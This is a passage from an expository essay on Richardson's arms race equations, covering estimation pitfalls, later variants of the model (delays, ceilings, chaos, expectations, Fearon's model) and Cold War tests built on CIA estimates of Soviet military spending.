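where xₜ is this year's level and xₜ₋₁ last year's. Smith points out that last year's arms are typically a very strong predictor of this year's. Someone who had forecast that each of the four powers would spend exactly what it had spent the year before would have been within 16% of the real figure in 15 cases out of 16. (The exception was Germany in 1913.) An equation that includes last year's level will therefore usually fit well, and the rival's arms may contribute almost nothing to the fit.

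Including last year's level also makes the estimates less trustworthy. Anything the equation leaves out, such as a diplomatic crisis, is likely to last for more than a year, so one year's error resembles the next. Least squares, the standard fitting method, then counts persistence in the errors as persistence in the arms level. Rattinger gives a formula for the simplest case, a single series with no other variables. If fatigue is 0.5 and half of each year's error carries over to the next, least squares will put fatigue at 0.2, however many years of data there are. In the worked example with reaction coefficients of 0.3, that mistake would make a stable race look like a runaway, because 0.2² is less than 0.3².

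Including measurable outside influences in the model greatly reduces this bias. But very short series bias the estimate in the opposite direction. With four observations, the estimate of how much carries over from year to year can average as little as 73% of the true value, which makes fatigue look too strong. Rattinger knew of no work on the bias in short series that grow explosively, which is the case that interests students of arms races.

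A high R-squared is also easy to get with few observations. Adding explanatory variables never lowers it, and it reaches 1 once there are as many coefficients as observations. Rattinger calculates that with six observations and four explanatory variables, an R-squared has to be above 0.99 to be significant at the usual 5% level. For four observations and two explanatory variables, as in the separate fits above, the threshold is 0.9975. The fits for both alliances exceed it even though all the signs are wrong.

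Richardson's own fit had only one explanatory variable and easily passes such a test, so chance is not the main objection to it. But adding the missing variables would require more data than a race of five or ten years provides. Rattinger describes the choice as between a model known to be incomplete and a complete one that nobody can estimate. He also mentions a 1971 model of the Middle East arms race that fitted impressively, although its explanatory variables moved together so closely that many of its coefficients were not significant. The two alliances' midpoint levels before 1914 also moved together closely, with a correlation of 0.97. Using levels from the start of each year instead changes the estimated reaction of France and Russia from −0.76 to about −4.9.

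### Series that rise together

Two series that both rise over time will be correlated even if they have nothing to do with each other. Unrelated series can also appear correlated without a steady trend. Suppose each country's budget changes by a random amount every year, starting from the previous year's level. Each budget will wander far from where it started, and over a few decades two such budgets will often appear to rise or fall together. Ordinary significance tests assume that a series keeps returning to a fixed average, so they give false positives far too often when applied to budgets like these.

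The usual remedy is to look for cointegration. Two wandering series are cointegrated if some fixed combination of them does not wander. For example, one country's budget might always drift back to about 1.4 times the other's. French and Russian spending was 1.37 times that of Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1909, reached 1.55 times in 1912 and fell back to 1.36 times in 1913. This looks like a return to a fixed ratio, as the lead-seeking version of the model would suggest, but five years of data are too few to establish that.

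Economists now routinely check for wandering and for cointegration before they build a model, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Clive Granger, the economist who developed the idea of cointegration. *The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) examines the Richardson model both for series that keep to a fixed average and for series that may wander. Even a firm finding of cointegration doesn't establish the cause. Two budgets can stay in proportion because each government reacts to the other's spending, or because both spend a fixed share of national incomes that happen to grow together.

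### Granger causality

In the 1960s Granger also devised the test that arms race researchers have used most to find out who reacts to whom. Researchers first forecast France's budget from its own past budgets, then add Germany's past budgets and see whether the forecast improves by more than chance would explain. If it does, German spending "Granger-causes" French spending. Researchers can run the test in both directions, and an arms race in Richardson's sense should give a positive result in both.

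This is a more demanding test than fitting a line to a total. It allows for the growth each country's spending would show on its own, so two countries whose budgets merely grow at separate steady rates should fail it. *Arms Race Modeling* applied such tests to twelve pairs of countries commonly regarded as being in arms races and found that, in most pairs, the two countries' spending was independent.

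But the test only measures prediction, which doesn't require causation. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) warns that when a third process drives two others, one of them may help predict the other even if changing the first would not affect the second. Suppose a crisis in the Balkans alarms both Germany and France, and the French parliament takes a year longer to vote the money. German spending would then predict French spending even if no one in Paris had looked at the German budget.

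A government can also react to what it expects to happen. Germany passed its army laws of 1912 and 1913 partly out of fear of what Russia would become. According to Stevenson, Russia's new railways and army expansion would not have had their full effect until about 1917. In a table of budgets, Germany's response would come before the Russian spending that provoked it, and someone using a Granger test might conclude that Germany was the cause. Smith mentions expectations as a further complication for this kind of inference.

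Yearly figures can hide a reaction entirely. The German army law and the French response to it both belong to 1913, so neither country's 1912 budget shows any sign of the exchange. Yearly figures can also make a reaction appear where there was none. Researchers who apply the test to brain recordings have studied this problem, because their instruments also take readings at intervals from something continuous. *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016) cites four decades of work on the resulting distortions, including false causality, although its own simple model did not produce any. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) simulated series in which one drove the other, then either skipped observations or averaged over them, much as a yearly budget adds up twelve months of decisions. The standard test was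 less reliable than two alternative measures, neither of which produced false causality.

A positive result is therefore a reason to look in the documents for a reaction, and a negative one is a reason to doubt that a strong reaction took a year or more to show, but neither result gives the value of k.

### Freedom to choose the equation

Researchers must make many choices before they can estimate the equations, starting with how to measure x. According to Smith, they have used the logarithm of military spending, military spending as a share of national income, and the number of warheads, among other measures. Comparing two countries' spending requires an exchange rate, and the results can depend heavily on which one researchers pick. They must also choose how many past years to include, what else to control for, and which period to study.

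Choosing among four measures, three lengths of delay, two sets of control variables and three periods gives 72 possible versions of the same test. If there is no reaction, and each version has the usual 5% chance of a false positive, three or four of them on average will still show one. A researcher who tries versions until one shows a reaction may in good faith report only that one. Smith warns that researchers can keep searching until they confirm whatever they already believed.

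The same freedom makes the model hard to refute. Every test of Richardson's equations also tests the chosen measure, the delay and the shape of the equation, and when it fails, nobody can tell which of them was at fault. The failure on the gap between the two alliances, for example, could be blamed on the idea of reaction, the assumption that the alliances were alike, or the use of budgets to measure a race that was largely about how fast armies could mobilise.

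## Later versions: delays, spending limits and deliberate choice

Most later researchers have changed Richardson's equations instead of abandoning them, by adding delays, capping spending, making each side react to something other than the rival's level, or giving each side a reason for what it does. The examples below start from the stable case used earlier, with fatigue coefficients of 0.5, reaction coefficients of 0.3, grievances of 10 and an equilibrium of 50 for each side.

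### Acting on old figures

In 1978 Hill published a version of Richardson's equations in which both sides act on figures that are τ years old:

dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax(t − τ) + g

dy/dt = lx(t − τ) − by(t − τ) + h

Here y(t − τ) means the rival's level τ years ago. The delay doesn't change the equilibrium, because at equilibrium the old and new figures are the same. But the two sides may no longer reach it, even when ab is greater than kl.

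The trouble is overshooting, and it is easiest to see in the gap between two identical sides. Let z = x − y. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

dz/dt = −(a + k)z(t − τ)

With no delay, the gap in the example closes at a rate of 80% a year, so it closes more slowly as it shrinks. With a delay, the leading side keeps cutting back after its lead has gone, because its figures date from when it was still ahead. It falls behind, and the other side then makes the same mistake. These swings get smaller over time if the delay is short and larger if it is long.

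On the borderline, the swings stay the same size, so the gap follows a regular wave such as cos(ωt). Its rate of change is −ω times its value a quarter of a cycle earlier. The equation therefore holds if ω = a + k and the delay is a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 divided by a + k. In the example, this is 1.57/0.8, or about 1.96 years.

Faria and Martynyuk prove the general condition. When ab > kl, the equilibrium is stable if and only if

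τ < π[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / [4(ab − kl)]

This is π/2 divided by the faster of the two rates at which the undelayed system returns to equilibrium. Hill's threshold was three times as long, and Faria and Martynyuk conclude that he made a minor mistake. The mistake matters in practice because Hill's formula would allow a delay of 5.9 years in the example, but with a delay of just three years the gap swings back and forth in cycles of nearly 11 years and grows about threefold with each one.

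Fatigue stabilises Richardson's race, but it makes a delay more dangerous. If both fatigue coefficients rise from 0.5 to 1, the longest safe delay falls from 1.96 years to 1.21, because each side corrects itself more sharply using old figures.

Faria and Martynyuk write that beyond the threshold the system "breaks into an irreversible race", which is misleading for the linear equations. In the example, the two sides' average level still settles at 50 unless the delay exceeds 7.9 years. Only the gap between them grows, with each side in turn leading by a wider margin, until the equations give one side a negative number of weapons. Faria and Martynyuk also study a nonlinear version, in which the swings may settle into a steady cycle. Whether they do depends on the exact shape of the added terms, so using the result to forecast crises, as Faria and Martynyuk hope to do, would require measurements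 they do not have.

### Whose figures are old

Hill's version assumes that each side is as slow to respond to its own level as to its rival's. This assumption causes the instability. Suppose instead that only the rival's level is out of date:

dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax + g

dy/dt = lx(t − τ) − by + h

Now look, as before, for distances from equilibrium that grow or shrink at a common rate r. They have to satisfy

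(r + a)(r + b) = kl·e^(−2rτ)

If r were zero or positive, the left side would be at least ab and the right side at most kl. That is impossible when ab > kl, so every real r is negative. Swings that grow or persist, for which r is complex, are ruled out in the same way, because the absolute value of the left side would still be at least ab and that of the right side at most kl. A stable race therefore stays stable however late news of the rival arrives.

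This kind of delay slows an unstable race but cannot make it stable. With reaction coefficients of 0.7, a two-year delay reduces the long-run growth rate from 20% a year to about 9%.

Faria and Martynyuk describe the delay as the time needed for intelligence, parliamentary debates and factory construction. Slow intelligence makes only a government's figures for its rival out of date. Slow construction can make both sides' figures out of date, because weapons arriving today were ordered several years ago, based on both sides' levels at the time. But a government can avoid this by counting weapons on order as though it already had them. If both governments do so, their orders follow the second pair of equations, and the race is stable at any delay. Hill's instability arises only if governments forget what they have ordered, or do not feel the cost of weapons until long after deciding to buy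 them.

The delay is one more number for a researcher to estimate or choose, but it allows Hill's version to predict oscillations, which Richardson's original equations cannot produce. If two rivals regularly overtook each other, that would be evidence for a delay. In the example, though, a cycle lasts at least eight years when the swings do not die away, so a ten-year race would contain at most one full cycle.

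### Ceilings and saturating responses

The simplest way to rule out endless growth is to put a ceiling on what each side can afford. In the unstable case with reaction coefficients of 0.7, if both sides start from zero and each has a ceiling of 500, their spending follows Richardson's path exactly for 12 years and then stops rising, so the ceiling would not be detectable in the first 12 years of data.

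If only one side is poor, its spending limit restrains both sides. Suppose one side cannot go above 200 while the other could reach 500. The poorer side stops at 200, still wanting more. The richer side then faces a constant threat of 200 and levels off at (0.7 × 200 + 10)/0.5 = 300, well below what it could afford. In this version, the end of a race may not be evidence of goodwill or of how much the richer side can afford.

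According to Smith, economists usually account for the budget by adding national income to the equation, although some assume a fixed stock of resources. Rattinger thought Caspary's 1967 nonlinear model was the most convincing account of how economic burdens slow an arms race. But the model's form made its coefficients hard to estimate from data, and later statistical studies used much cruder spending limits.

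A limit can also apply to the reaction instead of the budget. Beckmann and colleagues model a conflict as many small encounters. In each one, a side either escalates or backs down by a fixed step. A side is more likely to escalate when its rival is more aggressive, but the probability cannot go above 1, so the reaction levels off as the rival's level rises. If a side has a normal level of 10, a fatigue coefficient of 0.2 and steps that can move it up or down by at most 0.5 a year, it always ends up between 7.5 and 12.5.

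Beckmann and colleagues conclude that such a system has a stable equilibrium, and it may have two. If the probability of escalating rises steeply around the normal level, two identical sides will move away from 10 to a hostile equilibrium near 12.5 or a friendly one near 7.5, depending on where they start. As in the original model, the sides can move towards either more arming or more co-operation, but neither now continues without limit.

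Faria and Martynyuk limit a third part of the model, the grievances. They let grievances vary with both sides' arms but assume that propaganda cannot raise them beyond some maximum. This keeps a stable race within bounds but cannot stabilize an unstable one. When kl exceeds ab, the two sides' reactions to each other's arms alone drive the growth, and a limit on grievances does not change those reactions.

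### Chaos

In 1984 the physicist Alvin Saperstein proposed a limited version that can become unpredictable. Let x and y be the shares of their resources that two nations devote to arms. Each year's shares depend on the rival's share the year before:

xₜ₊₁ = 4c·yₜ(1 − yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = 4d·xₜ(1 − xₜ)

The constants c and d lie between 0 and 1. A nation's response rises with the rival's share until the rival is spending half its resources, and then falls. For two identical nations that start with equal shares, the shares settle at a constant value if c is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and about 0.89, they repeat in cycles. Above that they are mostly chaotic, meaning they never repeat and a tiny difference at the start eventually becomes a large one.

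At the extreme value of 1, two nations that begin by spending 20.0% of their resources spend 40% eight years later, but if they begin at 20.1%, they spend 13%. Nobody could measure military spending accurately enough to forecast which outcome would follow. Saperstein used chaos as a model for the outbreak of war because a small incident can have enormous consequences in a chaotic system.

This is hard to take literally, because in the chaotic range the nations sometimes devote about nine tenths of their resources to arms and respond to the most heavily armed rivals by spending less. At ordinary peacetime shares of about 5%, the curve is almost a straight line. The chaos also depends on the model's yearly steps, since two smooth continuous-time equations for two arms levels, with constant coefficients and no delay, cannot produce it.

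Chaos also makes the model harder to refute. A researcher can still check its forecasts for the next year or two, but a failed ten-year forecast no longer counts against it.

### Reacting to changes, and only to increases

In the version that Beckmann and colleagues prefer, each side reacts to the rival's rate of change instead of its level:

dx/dt = p(dy/dt) − ax + g

dy/dt = q(dx/dt) − by + h

The responses p and q are plain numbers. If p is 0.6, the first side adds 0.6 of a unit for every unit that the rival adds. Each rate now depends on the other, so the two equations have to be solved together, which gives

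dx/dt = [g − ax + p(h − by)]/(1 − pq)

and a matching equation for y. The race is stable if pq is less than 1. The fatigue coefficients, which were half of Richardson's condition, have dropped out of it. As long as they are positive, they affect only the speed.

Rivalry of this kind changes how quickly the two sides arm or disarm, but not the level at which they stop. With both responses at 0.6, two sides starting from zero each add 25 units a year, compared with 10 for a side with no rival, but they still stop at 20. Disarmament is also faster, because each side's cuts encourage the other's. Two sides at 40 would each cut 25 a year.

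If pq is above 1, the denominator is negative and every movement reverses. Two level sides that start above 20 run away, and two that start below 20 disarm completely. One belligerent side is not enough to cause this. A side that answers each new weapon with 1.5 of its own is harmless if its rival answers with only 0.5, since the product is 0.75. (Beckmann and colleagues' description of their four cases suggests that one response above 1 is enough for instability, but their equations require the product to be above 1.)

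If a rival stops building and keeps what it has, this version is easy to distinguish from Richardson's original, because the pressure stops instead of continuing. Without such a pause, estimation is harder than it was with the original equations. Each side's change helps to cause the other's in the same year, so a joint rise in two budgets does not show how much of the rise is due to p and how much to q.

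Rattinger questioned another of Richardson's assumptions, that a rival's cut has an equal and opposite effect to an increase of the same size. Many Western leaders in the 1970s maintained that the West had cut back while the Soviet Union kept building, which the equations could not explain. Rattinger suggested that countries might respond to increases but ignore decreases. In the most extreme version, each side reacts to the highest level its rival has ever reached.

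This turns the model into a ratchet. If one side in the stable example scraps all its arms, the other now stays at 50 throughout, instead of cutting back for a time. A temporary increase also has permanent effects. If one side jumps from 50 to 70, its rival climbs towards 62 and stays there, while the side that jumped falls back to about 57 and remains behind.

Rattinger also gave a milder form, in which the reaction coefficient can take one value when the rival is increasing its arms and another when it is not. The researcher then checks whether the two values differ. This is the easiest of these changes to test, provided that the rival sometimes cuts back. If both sides only ever build, the second value cannot be estimated.

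### The same equation from a deliberate decision

None of these changes answers Fearon's objection that Richardson's states make no choices about how much to arm or whether to attack. One reply is to show that a government pursuing a sensible goal would follow the same equations.

The lead-seeking version, in which a government closes the gap between the arms it has and m times what its rival has, is already of this kind. Let n be the further amount that it would want even with no rival, and a the speed at which it closes the gap:

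dx/dt = a(my + n − x)

Multiplying out gives Richardson's equation, with k = am and g = an. Economists call this stock adjustment, and Rattinger derives it in yearly steps.

In 1975 Intriligator derived equations of Richardson's type from the best strategies for a nuclear war, as Smith reports. A simple calculation shows how nuclear strategy can lead to them. Suppose a country wants 20 missiles to survive an all-out attack on its missile sites, as a deterrent. If each attacking missile destroys 0.6 of a missile on average, the country needs 0.6y + 20. If it makes up half of any shortfall each year, then

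dx/dt = 0.5(0.6y + 20 − x) = 0.3y − 0.5x + 10

This exactly matches the stable example. The "grievance" of 10 reflects only the number of surviving missiles the country thinks it needs, not resentment. If each missile carries several warheads and destroys 1.4 enemy missiles, k becomes 0.7 and the arms race grows without limit, even though neither government has become more fearful or hostile.

*Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974) models a war in which missiles take time to arrive and may hit silos that are empty because the enemy has already fired. As the war goes on, more silos are empty and attacking them achieves less. If the side that strikes first attacks both missiles and cities, it therefore starts with missiles and makes a single switch to cities. Each government uses the outcome of this imagined war to judge how safe a given pair of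 arsenals would make it. It then weighs that safety against what its people could otherwise consume and the upkeep of the weapons it already has.

When two governments both calculate, they are playing a game, and because their arms levels change over time as they play, it is a differential game. Simaan and Cruz (1975) treated Richardson's equations this way in *Formulation of Richardson's Model of Arms Race from a Differential Game Viewpoint*. A related paper, *Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control*, divides the race into stages. Each side follows a rule that gives its best action for any pair of current arms levels, and neither could do better by changing its rule alone. If the costs are quadratic, growing with the square of a shortfall or of an effort, the race has the same structure as Richardson's model.

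A single stage is enough to see why. Let u be the amount a government adds this year. It wants to be close to its desired level but dislikes large purchases, so it minimises

(x + u − my − n)² + cu²

The minimum is at u = (my + n − x)/(1 + c). Because the costs are squared, the amount the government adds is a linear function of its own level and the rival's. With c = 1, m = 0.6 and n = 20, the rule is once again 0.3y − 0.5x + 10. A full solution also accounts for later stages and the rival's replies, which changes the coefficients but leaves the rule linear.

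So Richardson's description of what people would do if they did not stop to think can also describe people who thought carefully. This only partly answers Fearon. The governments now choose how much to build, but they still cannot attack in the stage game, and war appears only in calculations in Brito and Intriligator's model.

The game makes one new kind of test possible. *Nash Equilibrium Strategies* suggests that researchers could predict Richardson's coefficients from the costs, instead of estimating them from the race they are meant to explain. But the costs include how much a government minds being behind, and budgets don't show that. The single-stage calculation can produce any positive k, and any a between 0 and 1, with a suitable choice of c and m, so a researcher who picks the costs to match the data hasn't explained anything.

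An event that affects the speed of building would be more informative. If a measures fatigue, doubling it on both sides while k and g stay the same reduces the equilibrium from 50 to 14. If a measures the speed of adjustment, doubling it also doubles k and g, and the equilibrium stays at 50. So if the second reading is right, new shipyards that let both navies build twice as fast should not change the final size of the fleets.

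### Responding to what the rival will have

A government ordering a battleship that will take three years to build ought to consider the fleet it will face when the ship is finished. Rattinger models such forecasts with adaptive expectations, in which each year's forecast of the rival's level is a weighted average of last year's forecast and the rival's actual level last year. If the two weights are equal and the rival adds 10 units every year, the forecast eventually becomes 20 units too low and stays that far off, an error that any competent intelligence service would notice.

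Adaptive expectations create a new identification problem when a single equation combines them with stock adjustment, as Rattinger's does. Suppose one government closes 70% of its shortfall each year and puts a weight of 0.8 on its old forecast, while another closes only 20% and puts a weight of 0.3 on its old forecast. The first builds quickly but updates its forecasts slowly, and the second does the opposite. Yet the combined equation has the same coefficients for both. Only a subtle pattern in the errors could distinguish them, and that pattern is unlikely to show up in a short series of budgets.

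A more alert government might extrapolate the rival's current growth over the next T years, and react to the result:

dx/dt = k[y + T(dy/dt)] − ax + g

A government that looks ahead reacts both to its rival's current level of arms, as in Richardson's model, and to how fast that level is changing. If both sides look T years ahead, stability requires klT² to be below 1 as well as ab to be greater than kl. In the stable example, looking up to 3.3 years ahead is safe, but looking further ahead sets off a runaway race. Brito and Intriligator give a similar warning. They build on an earlier model of Brito's, in which the equilibrium is stable if governments are short-sighted but may not be if they use current levels and growth rates to predict future levels.

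Economists' usual remedy for bad forecasts is to assume rational expectations, which means that people use all the information they have and make no systematic mistakes. With no surprises, each side then foresees its rival's level correctly:

dx/dt = ky(t + T) − ax + g

Correct foresight allows a calm outcome but does not rule out a pointless race. With a horizon of two years, both sides in the stable example can foresee a return to 50, and they get there faster than Richardson's nations do. But they can also foresee a race in which the excess above 50 grows by 69% a year. Each side then arms to meet the level it expects of the other, and both sides' forecasts come true. The coefficients are the same in both cases, with ab greater than kl.

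Economists commonly rule out explosive paths like this one by assuming that nobody expects them. That assumption is harder to justify when the model is supposed to explain a runaway arms race.

Models with rational expectations are also harder to test than any of the other revisions, because a government may be setting this year's budget in response to one its rival has not yet set. If the rival's build-up never comes, a defender of the model can say that the government had reasonably expected it. Smith and colleagues include expectations among the main issues in estimating action-reaction models. To test this version properly, a researcher would need forecasts recorded before anyone knew what the rival would do, such as old intelligence estimates.

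### A model in which states can attack

In Fearon's own model, two states choose in each period whether to build one unit of arms at a fixed cost, and then whether to attack. Arms accumulate and never wear out. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least R times as many arms as the defender. Fearon does not try to reproduce Richardson's equations with this model.

If the states are patient and conquest is valuable enough, two equal states build in step until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. They stop at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(R − 1), where R is the ratio of forces an attacker needs to win. If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, each side builds one unit. At two to one each builds two, and at 1.1 to one each builds eleven. As R approaches 1, the stopping level grows without limit. Richardson's equations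 always produce a runaway race when there is no fatigue. This model has no fatigue either, but the race usually stops because a one-unit lead eventually becomes too small to win with.

When Fearon makes the chance of victory depend smoothly on the balance of arms, the states may instead fight immediately, because both can see that building up to a safe level would cost more than it was worth. If one state wants territory and the other only wants security, being predictable would put either at a disadvantage, so each decides partly at random whether to build. The aggressive state may then be ahead and attack. In Fearon's model the prospect of war determines how far the build-up goes, whereas Richardson's equations can only describe a build-up that might lead to war.

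The rule for equal states is a bold prediction because it gives the final level of arms from military technology alone. Testing it would require knowing how large a lead the two governments believed would win a war, which defence budgets do not record. The prediction that unequal rivals choose at random whether to build is even harder to test, because almost any single history of building and not building is consistent with it.

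## The record for the Cold War and later rivalries

Richardson had five yearly budgets, while researchers who tested his equations on the Cold War had several times as many, from two hostile powers that watched each other closely. But most of them found little sign that either superpower's spending responded to the other's. In his 1992 doctoral thesis, *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis*, Aboughoushe sums up their work as suggesting that domestic forces overwhelmingly drove both American and Soviet arms purchases. He finds this perplexing because, in the standard theory of nuclear deterrence, each side has to keep up with the other so that neither can safely strike first.

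### Tests on military budgets

In 1977 Hollist tested eight explanations against American and Soviet data for 1948 to 1970, and different ones fitted the two countries. Richardson allowed each side its own coefficients but used the same three terms for both. If American spending follows one kind of equation and Soviet spending another, his model is wrong about at least one of them. But this is a weak test, because with eight explanations and only 23 years of data, chance variation can decide which fits best.

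Majeski and Jones's *Arms Race Modeling* found that in most of twelve supposed arms races, the two countries' spending was independent. In the others it was linked, but the data did not support the link that Richardson's equation describes.

They suggested a more general version, called a distributed lag model. Richardson's yearly equation uses only the rival's level last year, while the distributed lag model gives each of several past years its own coefficient. Suppose a government responds to every extra £1 million of its rival's spending with £20,000 after one year, £150,000 after two and £100,000 after three, because new weapons take that long to design and order. More than nine tenths of the reaction then comes in the second and third years, and a test limited to last year's level could easily miss most of it. But including three past years of both countries' budgets, plus a constant,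 means estimating seven coefficients, which is a lot for twenty or thirty yearly figures.

### Domestic forces and last year's budget

Smith describes how Gleditsch sorted the many explanations of why countries acquire arms. Some involve pressures inside a country, such as those from interest groups, or the country's character, such as authoritarian rule or leadership of an alliance. Others, including Richardson's, are based on relations with rivals and allies. Still others are based on features of the whole international system, such as long economic waves or new technology.

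The simplest domestic explanation is habit. A defence ministry starts from last year's budget, adds something for inflation and new programmes, and defends the result against the finance ministry. Last year's budget therefore predicts this year's almost as well on its own as it does with the rival's spending added.

This result is weaker evidence against Richardson's equations than it looks, because last year's budget includes the government's reactions from earlier years. Suppose 90% of each year's budget carries over to the next, and the government adds 5 pence for every pound its rival spent last year. If the rival permanently raises its spending by £100 million, the first year's response is only £5 million, which ordinary budget disputes could easily hide. But the responses accumulate, and the budget eventually rises by £50 million, about half of it within seven years. So a small coefficient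 on the rival's spending can still mean a strong reaction in the long run if the coefficient on last year's budget is large.

A carry-over of 90% means a fatigue coefficient of 0.1. If both countries are alike, the race is stable with a reaction coefficient, k, of 0.05 and runs away with one of 0.12, so a researcher would have to measure k to within a few hundredths to tell which kind of race it was.

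Domestic explanations are also hard to test when events affect both sides. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, recounts that after Stalin's death in 1953 the new premier, Malenkov, announced a pro-consumer policy. The CIA concluded that he meant it, and its estimates show Soviet defence spending falling from 1953 to 1955. Spending kept falling under Khrushchev, who sent millions of servicemen home. But the Korean War also ended in 1953, and American spending fell too. Both budgets could have fallen because of the new Soviet leaders, because the war was over, or because each government felt safer as the other cut back.

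### How much was the Soviet Union spending?

All of these tests need a figure for Soviet military spending. The real one was secret, so the CIA made its own estimate. According to the Business Week article *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977), analysts listed what the Soviet forces had and worked out what each item would cost to produce in the United States. They then converted the dollars into roubles, using many conversion ratios based largely on the prices of similar civilian goods. In 1977 those ratios still relied on Soviet prices from 1955, updated over the following twenty years.

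The agency therefore had two measures. The dollar total was what it would cost the United States to duplicate the Soviet forces, and the rouble total was what the forces cost the Soviet Union. Either could mislead a researcher. For the dollar total, for instance, the agency costed every Soviet soldier at American wages, so a pay rise for American troops made the Soviet army look more expensive. In current dollars, both countries' spending would rise in the same year even if the Soviet Union had changed nothing.

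The rouble total turned out to be much too low. According to Business Week, one analyst from the CIA and one from the Pentagon's intelligence agency obtained classified Soviet assessments of the country's real defence costs. The CIA published new estimates in May 1976, and Business Week broke down the change for 1975 as follows.

| Billions of roubles, 1975 | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
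| Research, development and testing | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Pay, food and personal equipment | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Maintenance and operations | 4.3 | 11.0 |
| Weapons and military construction | 5.5 | 21.0 |
| Total | 27.5 | 52.5 |

Noren gives somewhat higher totals because he uses spending as the Soviet Union might have defined it. On that definition, the estimate for 1970 rose from 29 billion roubles to 40–50 billion, and the estimate for 1975 from 34 billion to 55–60 billion.

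The CIA's revision raised both the level of its estimates of Soviet military spending and their growth rate for the early 1970s, which went from 3% a year to between 4% and 5%. Simply doubling every year's figure would have amounted to a change of unit, which alters k but not the fit. The revision changed the military share of national income even more. Business Week reports that the old figures had this share falling from about 12% in the mid-1950s to about 6% in the mid-1970s. The new ones put it at 11% to 13% for 1970 to 1975, with no sign of an increase. Some outside experts believed that it had risen from 8% or 9% in 1960 to 14% or 15% in 1975. A researcher who measured arming by its share of national income could therefore have used a Soviet series that fell, stayed level or rose, depending on the source.

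The CIA maintained that it had assessed the Soviet forces themselves correctly. It said that about 90% of the increase came from a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs, and that the missiles and tanks were the same ones it had counted before. Business Week doubted this. A CIA official had told Congress that Soviet military industry was about half as efficient as the agency had thought. That would double the cost of weapons, but the estimate for weapons and construction had nearly quadrupled. The agency might also have underestimated how many weapons there were, or how good they were. It had learned of some equipment on Soviet armoured vehicles only after Israel captured large numbers of them in 1973.

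### Reacting to an estimate

The errors also matter because a government can react only to what it believes its rival has. A test of American behaviour should therefore use the estimates that officials in Washington had at the time, mistakes included. Using today's corrected figures assumes that the president in 1970 was looking at a Soviet budget of 40 to 50 billion roubles, when his advisers believed it was 29 billion.

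Ostrom and Marra (1986), in *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, noted that a growing number of statistical studies cast doubt on any significant American reaction to Soviet spending, even though American officials routinely justified increases as a response to Soviet ones. They modelled the American budget as the outcome of several steps in the policy process, and included public opinion and a new estimate of Soviet spending. They concluded that the United States did react to estimated Soviet spending, and that this reaction directly caused a very substantial part of the American increases after 1978.

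This is the best statistical evidence for action-reaction in superpower budgets, and other evidence makes it plausible. Noren quotes a 1977 memorandum in which the defence secretary, Harold Brown, called the CIA's dollar figures "the best, single aggregated measure of US and Soviet defense efforts". Officials who relied on the figures that much may well have acted on them.

But the CIA overestimated the growth in Soviet military spending. Throughout the late 1970s it kept predicting that Soviet defence spending would rise by 4% to 5% a year. A review in 1982 found that spending on weapons had levelled off after 1975, and in 1983 the agency announced that weapons spending had been flat since 1976. A weapons budget that grew by 4.5% a year would have been 30% larger in 1982 than in 1976. If Ostrom and Marra are right, the United States was partly responding to an increase that had not taken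 place.

In Richardson's equations, each side always knows the other's true level of arms, so one side's restraint slows the other's arming. In this case the Soviet Union did slow down, but the United States sped up because it did not know this. Later versions of the model allow for a delay, in which a government learns the other's true level late. A delay does not fully account for this case, because for several years Washington had figures for a Soviet build-up that never happened.

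The episode also suggests that the Soviet Union was not reacting much. American spending rose after 1978, yet Soviet spending on weapons stayed flat into the early 1980s. CIA analysts offered several possible reasons, including technical delays, shortages of energy and raw materials, and perhaps a decision to spend less. A later draft, which the agency never issued, argued that the slower growth was most likely built into the Soviet five-year plans. A country that commits to its spending five years ahead may well react slowly to a rival, and a few years of figures aren't enough to tell a slow reaction from none. But if the Soviet Union did not react at all, l was zero and so was the product kl. The American reaction could then have raised American spending, but it could not have produced a spiral.

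It is also hard to treat the estimate as a cause of American spending because influence could run the other way. Becker (1980), in *CIA estimates of Soviet military expenditure*, blamed the controversy over the figures partly on their political sensitivity, since they bore on how much the United States spent. An official who wants a larger budget has a reason to prefer a high estimate of the rival's spending. Noren writes that the lower figures of 1983 met strong resistance at the top of the CIA and in the Defense Department, as they came when President Reagan's build-up was gathering momentum. If the politics behind the build-up also helped keep the estimate high, the estimate and American spending would rise together even if the estimate had no effect on spending.

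The revision of 1976 comes closer to a clean test, because the estimate of Soviet spending jumped by about 70% in a single year while Soviet forces, at least according to the CIA, stayed the same. The American push to arm should have jumped too if it was a reaction to spending in roubles, but not if it was a reaction to missiles and tanks. American spending did begin to rise within a few years, but so much else happened in those years, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, that the timing doesn't show which of the two the United States was reacting to. Noren also reports that the revision made people in Congress and the Pentagon distrust the estimates, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reaction to the new figure.

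### Superpowers that looked ahead

If governments anticipate each other, a test based on the rival's past spending may find no reaction even though each is watching the other carefully. Williams and McGinnis made this argument in a 1988 article that reported evidence of rational expectations in the superpower arms race. McGinnis and Williams (1989) extended it in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry* with a vector autoregression, in which every variable depends on the past values of all the variables. The researcher then simulates an unexpected change in one variable and follows its effects on the rest. Their variables were both countries' military spending, the diplomatic hostility between them, and American national income.

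McGinnis and Williams found that American and Soviet policies were close to those of two rational states that could forecast each other's behaviour. The system was stable, in that the effects of a wide range of surprises died away. As those effects faded, both countries' military spending rose and fell in cycles, and the American cycle was shorter.

The stability fits a race in which ab is greater than kl, but Richardson's original equations cannot produce the cycles. The cycles could come from delays, from governments looking ahead, or from domestic politics, since the system also included American national income.

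Cycles of different lengths also help to explain why researchers kept disagreeing. If American spending followed an eight-year cycle and Soviet spending a twelve-year one, both starting at a peak, they would move roughly together for the first few years. By the twelfth year, Soviet spending would be back at a peak and American spending at its lowest point. Someone who studied the early years would see two countries following each other, and someone who studied the years around the twelfth would see them moving in opposite directions, although the relationship between them had not changed.

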